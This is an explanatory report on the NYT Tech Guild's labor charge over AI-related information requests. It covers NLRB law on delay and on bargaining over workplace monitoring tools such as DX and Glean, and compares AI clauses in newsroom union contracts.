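An employer that promises to answer "in due course" can still break the law, because the Board treats an unreasonable delay as a violation, just as it does a refusal. A guide for union stewards published by Postal Reporter makes the same point. The union therefore does not have to prove that the Times meant never to reply.

The Board sets no fixed deadline for a response. An employer must make a reasonable effort to respond as promptly as the circumstances allow, and the Board considers how complex the request is and how hard the information is to get. It has found delays of four weeks, in a 1992 Postal Service case, and seven weeks, in Woodland Clinic (2000), to be unlawful. The 56 days between the first letter and the charge are therefore long enough that the delay could be unlawful, though employers get more time when requests are complicated.

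The Times can argue that this request was complicated. It covered the past, present and possible future of AI at a large company, and the company would have had to ask many departments to answer it.

The breadth of the request explains a late answer better than no answer. The union says it wrote three times and got no reply. A company that needs more time can say so, ask the union to narrow its questions, or send the easy parts first. Listing the AI tools that managers use to assess engineers would not take eight weeks. On the public record, the union therefore has the stronger argument about current uses of AI. Its case is weaker for uses still under consideration, where a careful employer might have needed the time. If the Times still had not replied by early December, more than eight months after the first letter, breadth alone would be a poor excuse.

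If the Times did reply after the union filed, the delay could still count against it, but the union would need to make sure that any formal complaint alleges delay as well as refusal. In Qwest, the judge found that the company had unreasonably delayed giving the union the handbook, but the Board struck out that finding because the complaint had not alleged delay.

### What the Board's dockets show

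The charge of 21 May 2026 is case 02-CA-388333, assigned to the NLRB's Manhattan office, Region 2, and listed as open. The signed charge is the only document on the docket, and the public can read it only by filing a freedom-of-information request. The docket lists the union's lawyer, Aaron Gladstone, but not the bargaining unit. The Times Guild's separate charge over AI information would presumably carry the same allegation, so the date is better evidence than the allegation that this charge is the Tech Guild's.

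Case 02-CA-387872, the charge of bad-faith bargaining and coercive rules that the union filed two days earlier, probably belongs to another dispute. The NLRB lists no related cases for either charge, and although the same law firm filed both, a different lawyer, Benjamin Dictor, represents the union in the earlier one. A bad-faith bargaining charge fits the Times Guild, which was negotiating a new contract that month, better than the Tech Guild, which already had one. A Times spokesperson complained that the union had left the company's wage proposals unanswered for 225 days, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. The link to the Times Guild is an inference, since this docket does not name a unit either.

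The union has long filed charges against the Times. The company is the respondent in all six earlier cases below, but only one is about information.

| Filed | Docket | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | NLRB 02-CA-281124 | Coercive statements | Withdrawn after 3 months |
| February 2022 | NLRB 02-CA-290964 | Changes made without bargaining | Withdrawn after 5 months |
| August 2023 | NLRB 02-CA-324466 | Bad-faith bargaining | Withdrawn after nearly 14 months |
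| May 2024 | NLRB 02-CA-343109 | Changes made without bargaining | Withdrawn after 7 months |
| October 2024 | NLRB 02-CA-352664 | Interrogation of employees | Withdrawn after 3 months |
| October 2024 | NLRB 02-CA-352678 | Refusal to furnish information | Still open in March 2026 |

None of these dockets lists a complaint or a ruling. A withdrawal can mean that the two sides settled, the union got what it wanted in some other way, or Board investigators found little to support the charge. The Board approved two of the withdrawals on 8 January 2025, less than three weeks after the Tech Guild ratified its contract, so the contract may well have resolved them. One was the interrogation charge, in which the union accused managers of questioning employees about whether they would strike. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that charge as part of the growing tension over the Tech Guild's strike threat.

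The union filed the information charge on the same day as the interrogation charge and through the same lawyer, which suggests that it also came from the Tech Guild's contract fight. The information charge stayed open when the other was withdrawn, but after seventeen months its docket listed only the charge itself. Investigators may do much work that the docket doesn't show, but the Tech Guild has little reason to expect a quick decision on its questions about AI.

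### From charge to order

If the regional office issues a complaint against the Times, lawyers for the Board's General Counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, will present the case to an administrative law judge. Either side can ask the Board members in Washington to review the judge's decision. The Board can't enforce its own orders, so if the Times refused to comply with one, the Board would have to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it.

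The union met the filing deadline, which is six months from the violation. In July 2026 the Board dismissed another union's allegations about information requests because that union had filed its charges more than six months after the employer clearly repudiated their agreements, according to a weekly case summary by the NLRB (2026).

The later steps can take years. The casino case, a dispute over one silent video, took 29 months from the charge to the Board's decision, and Qwest took 52. At The Washington Post, the local filed its charge in September 2022, the regional office did not issue a complaint until April 2025, and the judge ruled in January 2026. The Board would decide the Times case in October 2028 if it took as long as the casino case, or in September 2030 if it took as long as Qwest. The Tech Guild's contract expires in 2028, so the union might not get any information from a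 contested case in time to help with a grievance under that contract.

At Detroit Edison, the parties went ahead with the arbitration hearing on the understanding that the union could reopen the case if it later won access to the documents. The Tech Guild and the Times could make the same agreement. The union would avoid a long wait, but an arbitrator would first decide the case without the missing evidence.

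A win would also bring modest remedies. The Board ordered Qwest to stop withholding relevant information, hand over the handbook sections, post a notice about the violation for 60 days, and certify under oath that it had complied. It did not cancel anyone's discipline, and it has no power to impose a fine in a case like this. The Times would face much the same order, which would leave it free to keep using DX and Glean as before.

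An employer with a weak case therefore risks little by waiting. It mainly faces legal fees and some embarrassment, perhaps more for the Times than for most companies because a newspaper often demands records from others. The union's best hope is a settlement in which the Times answers the questions and the union withdraws the charge. Charges often end this way, and the company's promise to respond keeps that outcome possible.

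### The Board in 2026

The Board that might hear the case is Republican-led and has regained the quorum it needs to issue decisions, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, published on 5 December. Its General Counsel, Crystal Carey, issued a memorandum in August targeting Biden-era precedents. The duty to furnish information long predates them, and the Supreme Court has endorsed it, so the Board could not simply abolish it.

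The new majority has so far narrowed the duty only slightly. It protected bargaining notes and privileged documents, but it also ruled for the unions on the casino video and the Qwest handbook. James Murphy, David Prouty and Scott Mayer decided both of those cases without a dissent, and the three were still deciding cases together in July. The term of Prouty, a Democratic appointee, was due to end in late August, so a Times case could come before a different group.

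For the Tech Guild, a shortage of investigators may be a bigger problem than the views of the NLRB's members. *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the agency's workforce and inflation-adjusted budget have shrunk for years, while the number of workers under union contracts has risen, to 16.5 million in 2025. Boyle accuses Carey of responding to the backlog by making charges harder to file. The article is openly hostile to the administration, and it appeared in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, in partnership with a group that scrutinizes the executive branch. But a long decline in staff would fit the slow progress of the union's 2024 information charge, which began under the previous administration.

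## What notice and bargaining the law requires before monitoring

The union accuses the Times of breaching their contract by failing to notify the union about monitoring. Regardless of any contract, New York law requires employers to warn each employee about electronic monitoring, and federal law may require them to notify the union and bargain before changing how they monitor staff. Meeting one of these duties doesn't necessarily satisfy the others.

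| Source of the duty | Who gets notice | What the employer must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | Depends on clauses that aren't public | Depends on the same clauses | An arbitrator |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 52-c | Each employee | Give a written warning at hiring and post it at work | The state attorney general |
| National Labor Relations Act | The union | Give notice and a chance to bargain before a significant change | The Board |

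### New York's monitoring law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed section 52-c in November 2021, and it took effect on 7 May 2022, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Employee Monitoring New York Establishes New Requirements for Employers* (2021). Connecticut and Delaware already had similar laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law*.

The New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) gives the full text of the state's notice law, which covers any private employer with a place of business in the state that electronically monitors or intercepts its employees' phone calls, email or internet use. The employer must warn new employees in writing that it may monitor all such activity "at any and all times and by any lawful means," have them acknowledge the notice on paper or electronically, and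 post it where staff can easily see it.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that, and these sums are trivial for a company of the Times's size. The section has no provision for an employee or a union to sue.

It is unclear whether the law covers DX or Glean. Both copy records from workplace applications, which is different from intercepting an engineer's email or logging the websites they visit. But engineers use GitHub over the internet, so a lawyer could argue that a log of their activity there counts as a record of internet usage. The argument for covering Glean is stronger where a company lets it search email. The law exempts processes that manage the volume of email or internet traffic, but only if they exist solely to maintain or protect the computer system and don't target a particular individual.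 A manager who looks up one engineer's pull-request count could not rely on that exemption.

Even if the law covers both tools, a general notice at hiring would almost certainly be enough. The employer doesn't have to name the software, explain its purpose or mention discipline. An engineer who acknowledged the standard warning in 2023 would have no complaint under section 52-c about a dashboard introduced two years later. The position of staff who joined before the law took effect is less certain, because the written notice is due "upon hiring," but the posted notice should reach them too. The union has not publicly accused the Times of breaking this law.

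Such a notice would not satisfy a duty to the union. It goes to individuals, often years before the employer chooses a tool, and gives nobody a chance to negotiate. Under federal law, an employer with unionized staff must bargain with the union and can't substitute agreements with individual employees. An engineer's signature on a monitoring notice therefore doesn't waive the Tech Guild's right to bargain.

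State legislators have proposed stricter rules. In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers in writing about automated systems used in employment decisions. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on one to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice rules would apply to even the most harmless tools. The ban would have done little for the engineers Harnett describes, since a human manager decided what to do about their numbers, but the notice requirement might have helped them more.

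New York legislators have also proposed limits on electronic monitoring and automated employment decisions. Any bill from the 2025–2026 session that does not pass by the end of December will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### How hidden cameras became a subject for bargaining

An employer must notify the union and give it a chance to negotiate before changing wages, hours or other terms of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. If the two sides bargain in good faith and reach a deadlock, the employer can usually make the change unless the contract forbids it.

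The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), a case about food prices in a factory's cafeteria and vending machines. A subject is mandatory if it is "plainly germane to the 'working environment'" and isn't a core business decision, such as what to invest in.

The Board applied this test to hidden cameras in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997). It compared the cameras to physical examinations, drug tests and polygraphs, over which employers already had to bargain. All of them are ways to find out whether an employee has done something wrong, and the employee can be fired as a result. The Board also held that a company's choice to use hidden cameras has little to do with the basic direction of its business.

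Later cases make it difficult to read the ruling as mainly about privacy, even though the company had put cameras in places such as a restroom and a fitness room. In *National Steel Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Williams (2003) upheld the same rule for a camera in a manager's file cabinet. National Steel had installed it to find out who was using the office at night. The camera recorded an employee making long-distance calls, and the company fired him.

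The union then asked for information about all hidden cameras at the plant and said the company had to bargain before installing more. National Steel refused, arguing that hidden cameras are useless if everyone knows where they are. Williams replied that the Board had only ordered the company to negotiate, and that the two sides could agree on ways to keep the locations confidential. The company could still use hidden cameras, but it had to negotiate with the union over their use.

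Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in an area where employees occasionally worked and took breaks. The company fired five employees because of the footage and gave eleven others lesser punishments, Rogers (2005) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington. The court agreed with the Board that the company should have bargained first. According to a decision published by the Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs (2012), which reviews the federal cases, these cameras were in the working environment, unlike those at Colgate-Palmolive.

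The fired workers still didn't get their jobs back. The Board had found a violation but denied them reinstatement and back pay, and the court sent that question back to the Board, according to Mondaq. In 2007 the Board denied them again, ruling that the company had fired them for misconduct and that federal law bars the Board from reinstating people dismissed for cause. Times engineers might face the same obstacle if they tried to get a warning canceled because the Times had failed to bargain. But they would have a better argument than the Anheuser-Busch workers, who had broken rules that existed before the cameras. An engineer who fell short of a new benchmark could argue that the Times should have bargained over the benchmark itself.

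### A tool that everyone knows about

According to Harnett, the Times announced DX to its engineers, then began using the software's data for a different purpose. The camera cases don't settle whether such a change requires bargaining.

*Colgate-Palmolive* left open whether employers must bargain over surveillance that staff can see, according to McNees' *More on Workplace Surveillance* (2022). An employer might cite a federal appeals court ruling from the same year as *Colgate-Palmolive*, which held that unconcealed video cameras in a common work area did not violate workers' right to privacy. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Law at Work* (1997) contrasts that privacy ruling with the Board's ruling on bargaining. A union may still have a right to negotiate over surveillance even if workers have no privacy claim. One of the Board's own comparisons was to drug tests, which workers know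 they are taking, so the duty to bargain may not depend on secrecy.

In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), the Board ruled that a company broke the law by installing cameras in its trucks without bargaining. Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers* (2024) describes the union's complaint as being about the decision to install them. The ruling suggests that monitoring doesn't have to be secret to violate the law, though the dispute was mainly about whether the contract already gave the company permission.

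The purpose of a device may matter more than whether it is hidden. National Steel relied on *Quazite* (1994), an earlier Board decision that an employer did not need to bargain over a security camera. Williams rejected the comparison because that camera was there to watch a faulty alarm wire, "not to monitor employees as they went about their daily tasks." As long as DX measured only the company as a whole, the Times could have compared it to that camera. Once managers began quoting individual counts in disciplinary meetings, as Harnett says they did, DX was producing evidence about particular people that could affect their jobs. Those features mattered to the Board in *Colgate-Palmolive*.

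The Times could reply that managers have always judged engineers on their output and that DX only adds up records they could already read. The Board accepted a similar argument in *Rust Craft Broadcasting* (1976), where an employer replaced handwritten time records with a time clock. Employees already had to record their hours, so the Board saw the clock as a more dependable way to enforce an existing rule and did not require bargaining. An employer must bargain over a change only if it is material, substantial and significant.

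That argument would work well for Glean. A manager who uses it to find an engineer's comments on a project is doing an old task faster, and the union has given no example of a manager searching for someone in order to judge them. The argument would be less convincing for DX. A time clock doesn't change how many hours people must work, but the benchmark did change what managers expected of engineers if the Times had never before expected them to match an industry figure. The union could argue, without relying on the camera cases, that the company had introduced a productivity standard, which employers generally have to bargain over.

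Much would then depend on what the union knew and when it objected. A union that learns of a planned change normally has to ask for bargaining promptly, unless the employer has already made up its mind. In *Ford*, the Supreme Court held that management does enough if it honors a specific request to bargain about changes it has made or is about to make. The union's letters of March, April and May 2026 asked for information. The union's public account doesn't mention a request to bargain over DX or Glean, but the letters might contain one.

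An earlier failure to object wouldn't necessarily hurt the Tech Guild. National Steel had occasionally used hidden cameras for fifteen years. It argued that the union had known about them, had never made a timely request to bargain, and had asked the company to have union members install them. Williams held that the union had not given up its right to bargain in the future. By the same reasoning, engineers who tolerated DX as a company-wide survey did not agree to let managers use it on individuals.

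### When a contract gives up the right to bargain

Even if monitoring is a mandatory subject of bargaining, the Times may not have to bargain over it again if the contract already lets management decide. The Board has twice in recent years changed its standard for how explicit the contract has to be.

Under *MV Transportation* (2019), which the Board decided during Donald Trump's first term, an employer could make a change on its own if the change fell "within the compass or scope" of the contract. Lawyers call this test "contract coverage." National Law Review's *NLRB Limits Employers' Ability to Make Unilateral Changes* explains that the Board read the contract in the ordinary way, so a broad statement of management's powers could cover actions nobody had mentioned in negotiations.

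The Board overruled that decision in *Endurance* on 10 December 2024. Its three Democratic members formed the majority, and its one Republican, Marvin Kaplan, dissented. The Board returned to an older test, under which a union keeps its right to bargain unless it has clearly and unmistakably waived it. A waiver requires the two sides to "unequivocally and specifically express their mutual intention" to let the employer act alone, according to Proskauer's *NLRB Returns to Exacting Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Standard*. The Board had used this test for more than 70 years before 2019, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*.

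If the Tech Guild's contract had Politico's clause on performance metrics, the outcome could depend on which test the Board applied. Under *MV Transportation*, the Times would probably win, since a pull-request benchmark is a performance metric on any ordinary reading. Under *Endurance*, the union could argue that it never specifically agreed to let managers use DX figures in discipline, and the Board would probably agree.

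The privacy and monitoring clauses the union cites in its grievances could work against it under *MV Transportation*. The Times could argue that the two sides had already negotiated over monitoring and put the result in the contract, so it had no duty to bargain again. The union would then have to show an arbitrator that managers broke those clauses.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about the test. The court in Washington rejects the waiver standard and can review any Board ruling, according to the NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*. If the Times lost before the Board under *Endurance*, it could therefore appeal to a court that applies a test more favorable to employers. But that court ruled against Anheuser-Busch, so appealing there would help the Times only if its contract has suitable wording.

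### The General Counsel's campaign against *Endurance*

In 2026 the Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, began trying to bring back *MV Transportation*. In a memorandum of 26 August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) told regional offices that she had already argued against *Endurance* in a brief to an administrative law judge. The judge can't overrule the Board, so her argument will have to reach the Board's members. She told the regions to keep applying current law in the meantime.

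Carey also plans to challenge two 2023 rulings, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*, that limit an employer's ability to defend a change by pointing to its past practice. She wrote that they slow contract talks by requiring bargaining even where an employer has long acted the same way. If the Board agreed with her, the Times might argue that it had always adjusted how it measured its engineers. But the union says managers started applying benchmarks to individuals only in the months before it filed, which is hardly long enough to establish a practice.

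Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) explains that, by custom, the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes. The Republican majority has had enough members to do so since August. It reversed its first precedent in September, discarding tests that had protected workers who lost their tempers on picket lines and in similar situations, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *Endurance* appears to have still been in force in early December, but the union would be unwise to count on it lasting. The Board usually applies a new rule to pending cases, so a charge filed under *Endurance* could be decided under the test that favors employers.

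*Colgate-Palmolive* is not on Carey's list of precedents. If she succeeds, employers will still have to bargain over hidden cameras, but more of them will be able to argue that their contracts already cover the subject.

### The surveillance memo of 2022

The Board's previous General Counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, wanted to restrict workplace monitoring in another way. In *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, Abruzzo (2022) was concerned with workers' right to organize and act together, which Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects for union and non-union workers alike. She worried that constant surveillance would make people afraid to talk to each other about pay or a union.

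Abruzzo proposed that the Board presume an employer had broken the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from legally protected activity. The employer could defend itself by showing a business need that outweighed the harm. Even then, it would normally have to tell employees which technologies it used, why it used them, and what it did with the information.

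That last requirement would have suited the Tech Guild, but a General Counsel can only argue for a new rule, and the Board never adopted this one. Abruzzo's successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Acting NLRB General Counsel Sets New Direction with Rescission Memorandum* (2025). He also withdrew several others and described a backlog that was "no longer sustainable," according to the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*.

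The withdrawal did not affect *Colgate-Palmolive*, the rest of the law on bargaining, or the older rule against spying on union activity. A manager who used Glean to find out which engineers had been discussing a strike could break that rule regardless of Abruzzo's theory. The union has not accused anyone at the Times of doing so, and a pull-request count does not show who supports the union.

### An argument the union has not made to the Board

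The charge of 21 May doesn't allege that the Times failed to bargain over monitoring, so the Board has not been asked to decide whether DX is like a hidden camera or which waiver test applies.

The camera cases could still help with the charge the union did file. Williams reasoned that because employers must bargain over hidden cameras, information about them is necessarily relevant to a union's work. If the Times must also bargain over monitoring engineers through DX, it would struggle to argue that questions about the tool are irrelevant, even if the contract let managers use it as they liked.

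The union may have had good reason to leave out the bargaining claim. According to Sato, the union believes its contract requires the Times to bargain, so an arbitrator can consider much of the same argument. In such cases, the Board sometimes puts bargaining charges on hold and waits for the arbitrator. It is less willing to wait when a union is asking for information.

It may be too late to add the claim. The six-month deadline runs from when the union clearly learns of a violation, and by May Harnett was already describing the change in how managers used DX. The union could try to amend its existing charge, but it would have to persuade the Board that a failure to bargain over monitoring is closely related to a refusal to answer questions about AI. If the Times has made another significant change since then, such as a new benchmark or a new use of Glean, the union would have six months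 to file a charge about that.

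## How much say over AI unions have won in their contracts

Harnett told Sato that the Tech Guild accepts AI at work but thinks workers should have a say in how the company deploys it. Union contracts provide anything from a meeting twice a year to a veto. The NewsGuild counts more than three dozen newsroom contracts that now mention AI, and they differ widely in how much control they give the union.

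### From a committee seat to a ban

Unions have the least say when their contracts provide only for discussion. Management hears the union's views, usually in a committee, and then decides alone, as under the Tech Guild's own AI clause. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and PCMag, agreed to a slightly firmer version in July 2024. According to Nieman Lab (2024), if the company goes ahead with generative AI tools, it must form an "AI subcommittee" with seats for union members to discuss its plans. The union hears about the plans but can't block a tool.

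A union with a right to advance notice learns of a tool before the employer introduces it. If it can also bargain over effects, it can negotiate what the tool does to jobs, pay and workload, but not whether the company adopts it. Contracts often include both rights. ABC News agreed to both in a three-year contract that its journalists ratified in early 2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Management must give notice before it brings AI systems into newsroom workflows, negotiate over their potential impact and meet the union twice a year. It also cannot lay off current employees because of generative AI. FT Specialist, a division of the Financial Times, agreed in 2023 to discuss any "new technology" in advance and gave its union "the right to bargain expeditiously" over the effects. Politico's 60-day clause belongs at this level too.

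A consent requirement goes further, because the employer can't act until someone agrees. Ziff Davis may not use generative AI to impersonate an employee without that employee's permission. In April 2026, staff at EdSource, a California education news site, demanded that the union, as well as management, approve generative AI tools for the newsroom, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

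Some contracts also ban particular uses of AI. The New Republic's contract lets union members use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as "a primary tool" for creating it. The magazine may not use AI to lay off union-represented staff, cut their pay or fill vacancies. Current Affairs, a small magazine, agreed in autumn 2026 to a complete ban on using generative AI to write articles or make art, according to NewsGuild's *Current Affairs staff ratifies contract with the Chicago News Guild*.

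A memorandum between Harvard University and one of its unions may leave the union worse off than having no AI clause. Under the *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*, Harvard may use AI "in its sole discretion," and the union may raise concerns in a joint committee. If AI directly affects working conditions, Harvard will bargain over the effects as far as federal law requires, which it would have had to do anyway. The union also agreed to withdraw its own AI proposal. A union with no AI clause can still argue that the employer must bargain before it introduces a monitoring tool. Harvard's union would struggle to make that argument, because "sole discretion" reads like the explicit waiver that the Board's current test requires.

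### What these clauses would have done about DX and Glean

Most of these clauses deal with published work and job losses, so they don't fit the Tech Guild's complaint well. The table shows roughly what each would have done in the Tech Guild's contract.

| Clause | DX benchmarks for individuals | Managers' searches in Glean |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News: notice and bargaining over impact | Doubtful, since a plain pull-request count isn't AI | Notice of the tool and talks about its impact |
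| FT Specialist: talks on "new technology" | Talks when DX arrived, but perhaps not when its use changed | Talks when Glean arrived |
| Ziff Davis: AI subcommittee | Probably nothing | A place to ask how managers would use it |
| The New Republic: limits on editorial use | Nothing | Nothing |
| Current Affairs: ban on AI writing and art | Nothing | Nothing |
| Harvard: employer's sole discretion | Probably nothing | Discussion, and any bargaining over effects that the law requires |

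The New Republic's limit applies only to how "bargaining unit employees" use AI, so it doesn't restrict managers, who aren't in the unit. Ziff Davis must label AI-generated content and have a human editor review it, but that rule covers published content, not disciplinary letters. The bans on layoffs caused by AI wouldn't help much either, because a company that fired an engineer over a low pull-request count would call it a dismissal for poor performance.

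The notice clauses have a different weakness because they apply when an employer introduces a tool. By Harnett's account, the Times announced DX openly, and the trouble began when managers used its data to scrutinize individual workers. Under a clause like FT Specialist's, the union might have attended a meeting about improving the developer experience and had no clear right to another when the purpose changed. The Tech Guild would have needed a right to notice of each new use.

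A rule limiting what data can be used for would have helped more. Politico's ban on using security footage to evaluate job performance is one such rule. A similar ban on citing individual productivity data in discipline would have forbidden what Harnett describes, whether or not the software counted as AI. A milder rule could let managers use such data if they showed the engineer the period covered and the comparison group. For Glean, the rule could require managers to check every claim in an AI-written summary against the original documents before acting on the summary.

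Unions outside journalism have also been trying to get involved earlier. The Markup's *Fearing AI will take their jobs, workers plan a long battle* (2025) describes a conference where union representatives unanimously urged workers to bargain over how employers use AI and other technology. Many wanted committees in which management would have to discuss a tool before introducing it. That year, grocery workers were preparing to challenge self-checkout stands, and nurses were preparing to contest AI tools in their work. The committees would offer only discussion, but hearing about a tool early gives a union more time to organize against it.

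### The Times Guild's demands

At the Times, the Times Guild has asked for something close to a rule on what AI may be used for. Isaac Aronow, a negotiator and co-chair of the unit's AI subcommittee, told Axios that the guild wants protections against the use of AI in performance reviews. The wording isn't public. Such a rule would presumably cover a manager who asked Glean to draft a review, but it might not cover a simple count from DX. Aronow told NewsGuild-CWA that management was "pushing hard" for the newsroom to use Glean, which gives the demand a practical basis.

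In January 2026 the unit also proposed that the Times disclose AI use in stories and let journalists remove their bylines if the paper didn't, according to TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks*. It asked for a fund that would give employees 25 percent of the net revenue from licensing content to AI companies, and later pressed for human oversight of any AI use. Aronow said the existing contract already had strong language on automation and subcontracting, so the unit had less need for a new clause on job losses.

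Management struck out the entire proposal at the second bargaining session and replaced it with the Tech Guild's committee clause. Aronow pointed out that the newsroom already had such a committee. In February the company offered to accept the union's terms on accommodations for disabled employees if the union accepted the single paragraph on AI. The Times Guild told members that management was holding the accommodations "hostage." The Times replied that both texts resembled language the NewsGuild had recently agreed to for another Times unit, and that "the same logic applies to both proposals."

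That was a fair point, and it shows how a weak clause can spread from one contract to another. The Tech Guild had accepted the paragraph in its first contract, which it won after a strike, and fourteen months later the company was using it as a model for a unit twice the size. Aronow says a later company draft also contained a waiver of union rights, though management wouldn't call it one. If he is right, the draft may have been closer to Harvard's memorandum than to the Tech Guild's clause.

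In late February, management offered not to create a digital replica of anyone's image, voice or likeness without consent. Sources with direct knowledge told CJR that the company's proposals also addressed concerns about AI in performance reviews, but nobody has published the terms. At a session on 27 April, management rejected or altered most of the unit's AI proposals, including the one on human oversight.

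In February the newsroom unit made its own complaint about monitoring, saying the company was using badge swipes to enforce office attendance, according to Fox Business' *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid work*. The unit had asked for information about this and about current and planned uses of AI. It told its members that management dismissed most of the questions with phrases such as "overly broad" and "speculative." The company also rejected a proposal to tell employees which editors and human resources staff had contributed to their evaluations.

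### From the rally to the gala

The Times Guild's contract expired on 28 February 2026. Federal law generally keeps the old pay and working conditions in place while the two sides bargain, but the unit had no new AI terms.

*After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired* (Labrie, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees walked out of the Midtown headquarters on 20 May to rally for a contract. Jim Luttrell, a senior editor who chairs the unit, said that management agreed about what the AI protections should be but didn't want to "put it in a contract," according to Fox News' *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract, AI protections*. The day before the rally, the union filed a charge after "Fair Contract Now" signs disappeared from desks. An unnamed Times insider blamed the cleaning crew. The Board's records show a charge of bad-faith bargaining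 and coercive rules with the same date, so that charge is very likely the Times Guild's.

A Times spokesperson answered the rally by saying that the company had waited 225 days for a response to its wage proposals. Counting back from 20 May gives 7 October 2025, nearly five months before the old contract expired and about three months before bargaining began in January. The figure overstates how slow the union was in bargaining, although more than four months without a reply on pay would still be a long time. Axios reported that the unit gave feedback on the company's offer in January, though that feedback may not have covered wages. The spokesperson's complaint was about pay, and the two sides had already exchanged several drafts on AI.

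The unit protested at the newspaper's anniversary gala on 17 September, accompanied by a truck with a digital billboard. Katz (2026) reported in *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested* that the union later said a police officer had warned protesters they could be arrested if they entered a restricted area, and that it accused management of trying to "silence" them. A week after the protest, health care costs and AI were still in dispute, according to Phillips (2026) in *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK*. As of 17 November, more than eight months after the contract expired, the NewsGuild of New York had announced no settlement.

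### Why the union wants it in writing

The Times's editorial principles prohibit generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, as CJR points out, but the company was reluctant to put that rule in the contract. The two sides disagree less about the rule than about who can change it. Aronow said that management had promised not to publish AI-generated text "but they could change their minds at any moment." A company can rewrite its own policy at any time and nobody outside can make it comply, whereas a contract clause normally lasts until the contract expires and an arbitrator can enforce it, as happened at Politico.

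Harnett's account of DX is an example of the same problem. The engineers had no obvious way to hold managers to their announced purpose for DX, and a contract clause limiting it to that purpose would have given them one.

At McClatchy, a newspaper chain whose AI tool repackages reporters' stories, the wording of a union contract can affect whether reporters' bylines appear on the results. An executive said the company would use the bylines wherever a union contract didn't forbid it. When CJR looked in April, the chain's Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union contract, was crediting the reporter by name on such stories. At McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, which had the same tool and a contract with AI provisions that took effect in February, reporters were withholding their bylines.

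Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, thinks unions have to act early. She told CJR that if contracts across the industry give employees no say over AI tools, "that quickly becomes a standard." The Times used the Tech Guild's paragraph in the newsroom talks, which supports her view.

### Why managers resist

Marc Lacey, a managing editor who represents the company in the talks, objects to writing AI restrictions into "a contract lasting several years." In a letter to staff quoted in TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper’s AI Policies as ‘Woefully Inadequate’*, he argued that the newspaper has to stay flexible because the technology changes so quickly. He told NewsGuild-CWA that the Times favored safeguards but thought it "imprudent" to focus on adding restrictions to the contract. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, made the same argument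 to CJR: "It's just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up."

A serious objection to detailed rules is that they can go out of date before the contract expires. The Tech Guild's contract runs from the end of 2024 to 2028, and AI coding tools have changed engineers' work a great deal since it began. A clause that named approved tools or capped the share of AI-written code would probably be out of date by now. The company would need the union's agreement to change it, and the union might ask for something in return.

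The objection is much weaker against rules about what AI may be used for. A requirement that a human check the evidence before disciplining someone makes just as much sense after the model changes. Fast change also gives workers a reason to want binding terms, because they can't foresee how managers will use a tool after it arrives.

Contracts can also bind an employer without fixing every detail in advance. MinnPost, a nonprofit news site in Minnesota, agreed to follow the AI guidelines of the Associated Press and the Society of Professional Journalists, which both groups can update. Another option is a reopener, a clause that lets either side renegotiate one subject before the contract expires. A reopener on AI would address much of Lacey's worry about long contracts, though it would also give the union another chance to ask for more.

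Some managers have made concessions on AI after first resisting them. Evans told CJR in April that ProPublica didn't see the contract as a useful place for explicit guarantees. Its staff held a one-day strike that month, and by the end of July they had a first contract that the NewsGuild of New York says "mandates transparency around the use of AI." At The Seattle Times, management struck out all the union's AI proposals in the spring, according to NewsGuild's *Newsletter*. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reported that by 30 September management had agreed that AI wouldn't interview sources or write stories, but the union was still picketing for a guarantee that AI wouldn't replace any newsroom jobs.

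Employers seem most willing to accept limits on things they have little wish to do, such as cloning a reporter's voice. They resist more when a clause would cost them money or limit how they manage staff. A ban on quoting DX figures in disciplinary meetings would be one of the harder concessions to win because Times managers, if Harnett is right, already find those figures useful.
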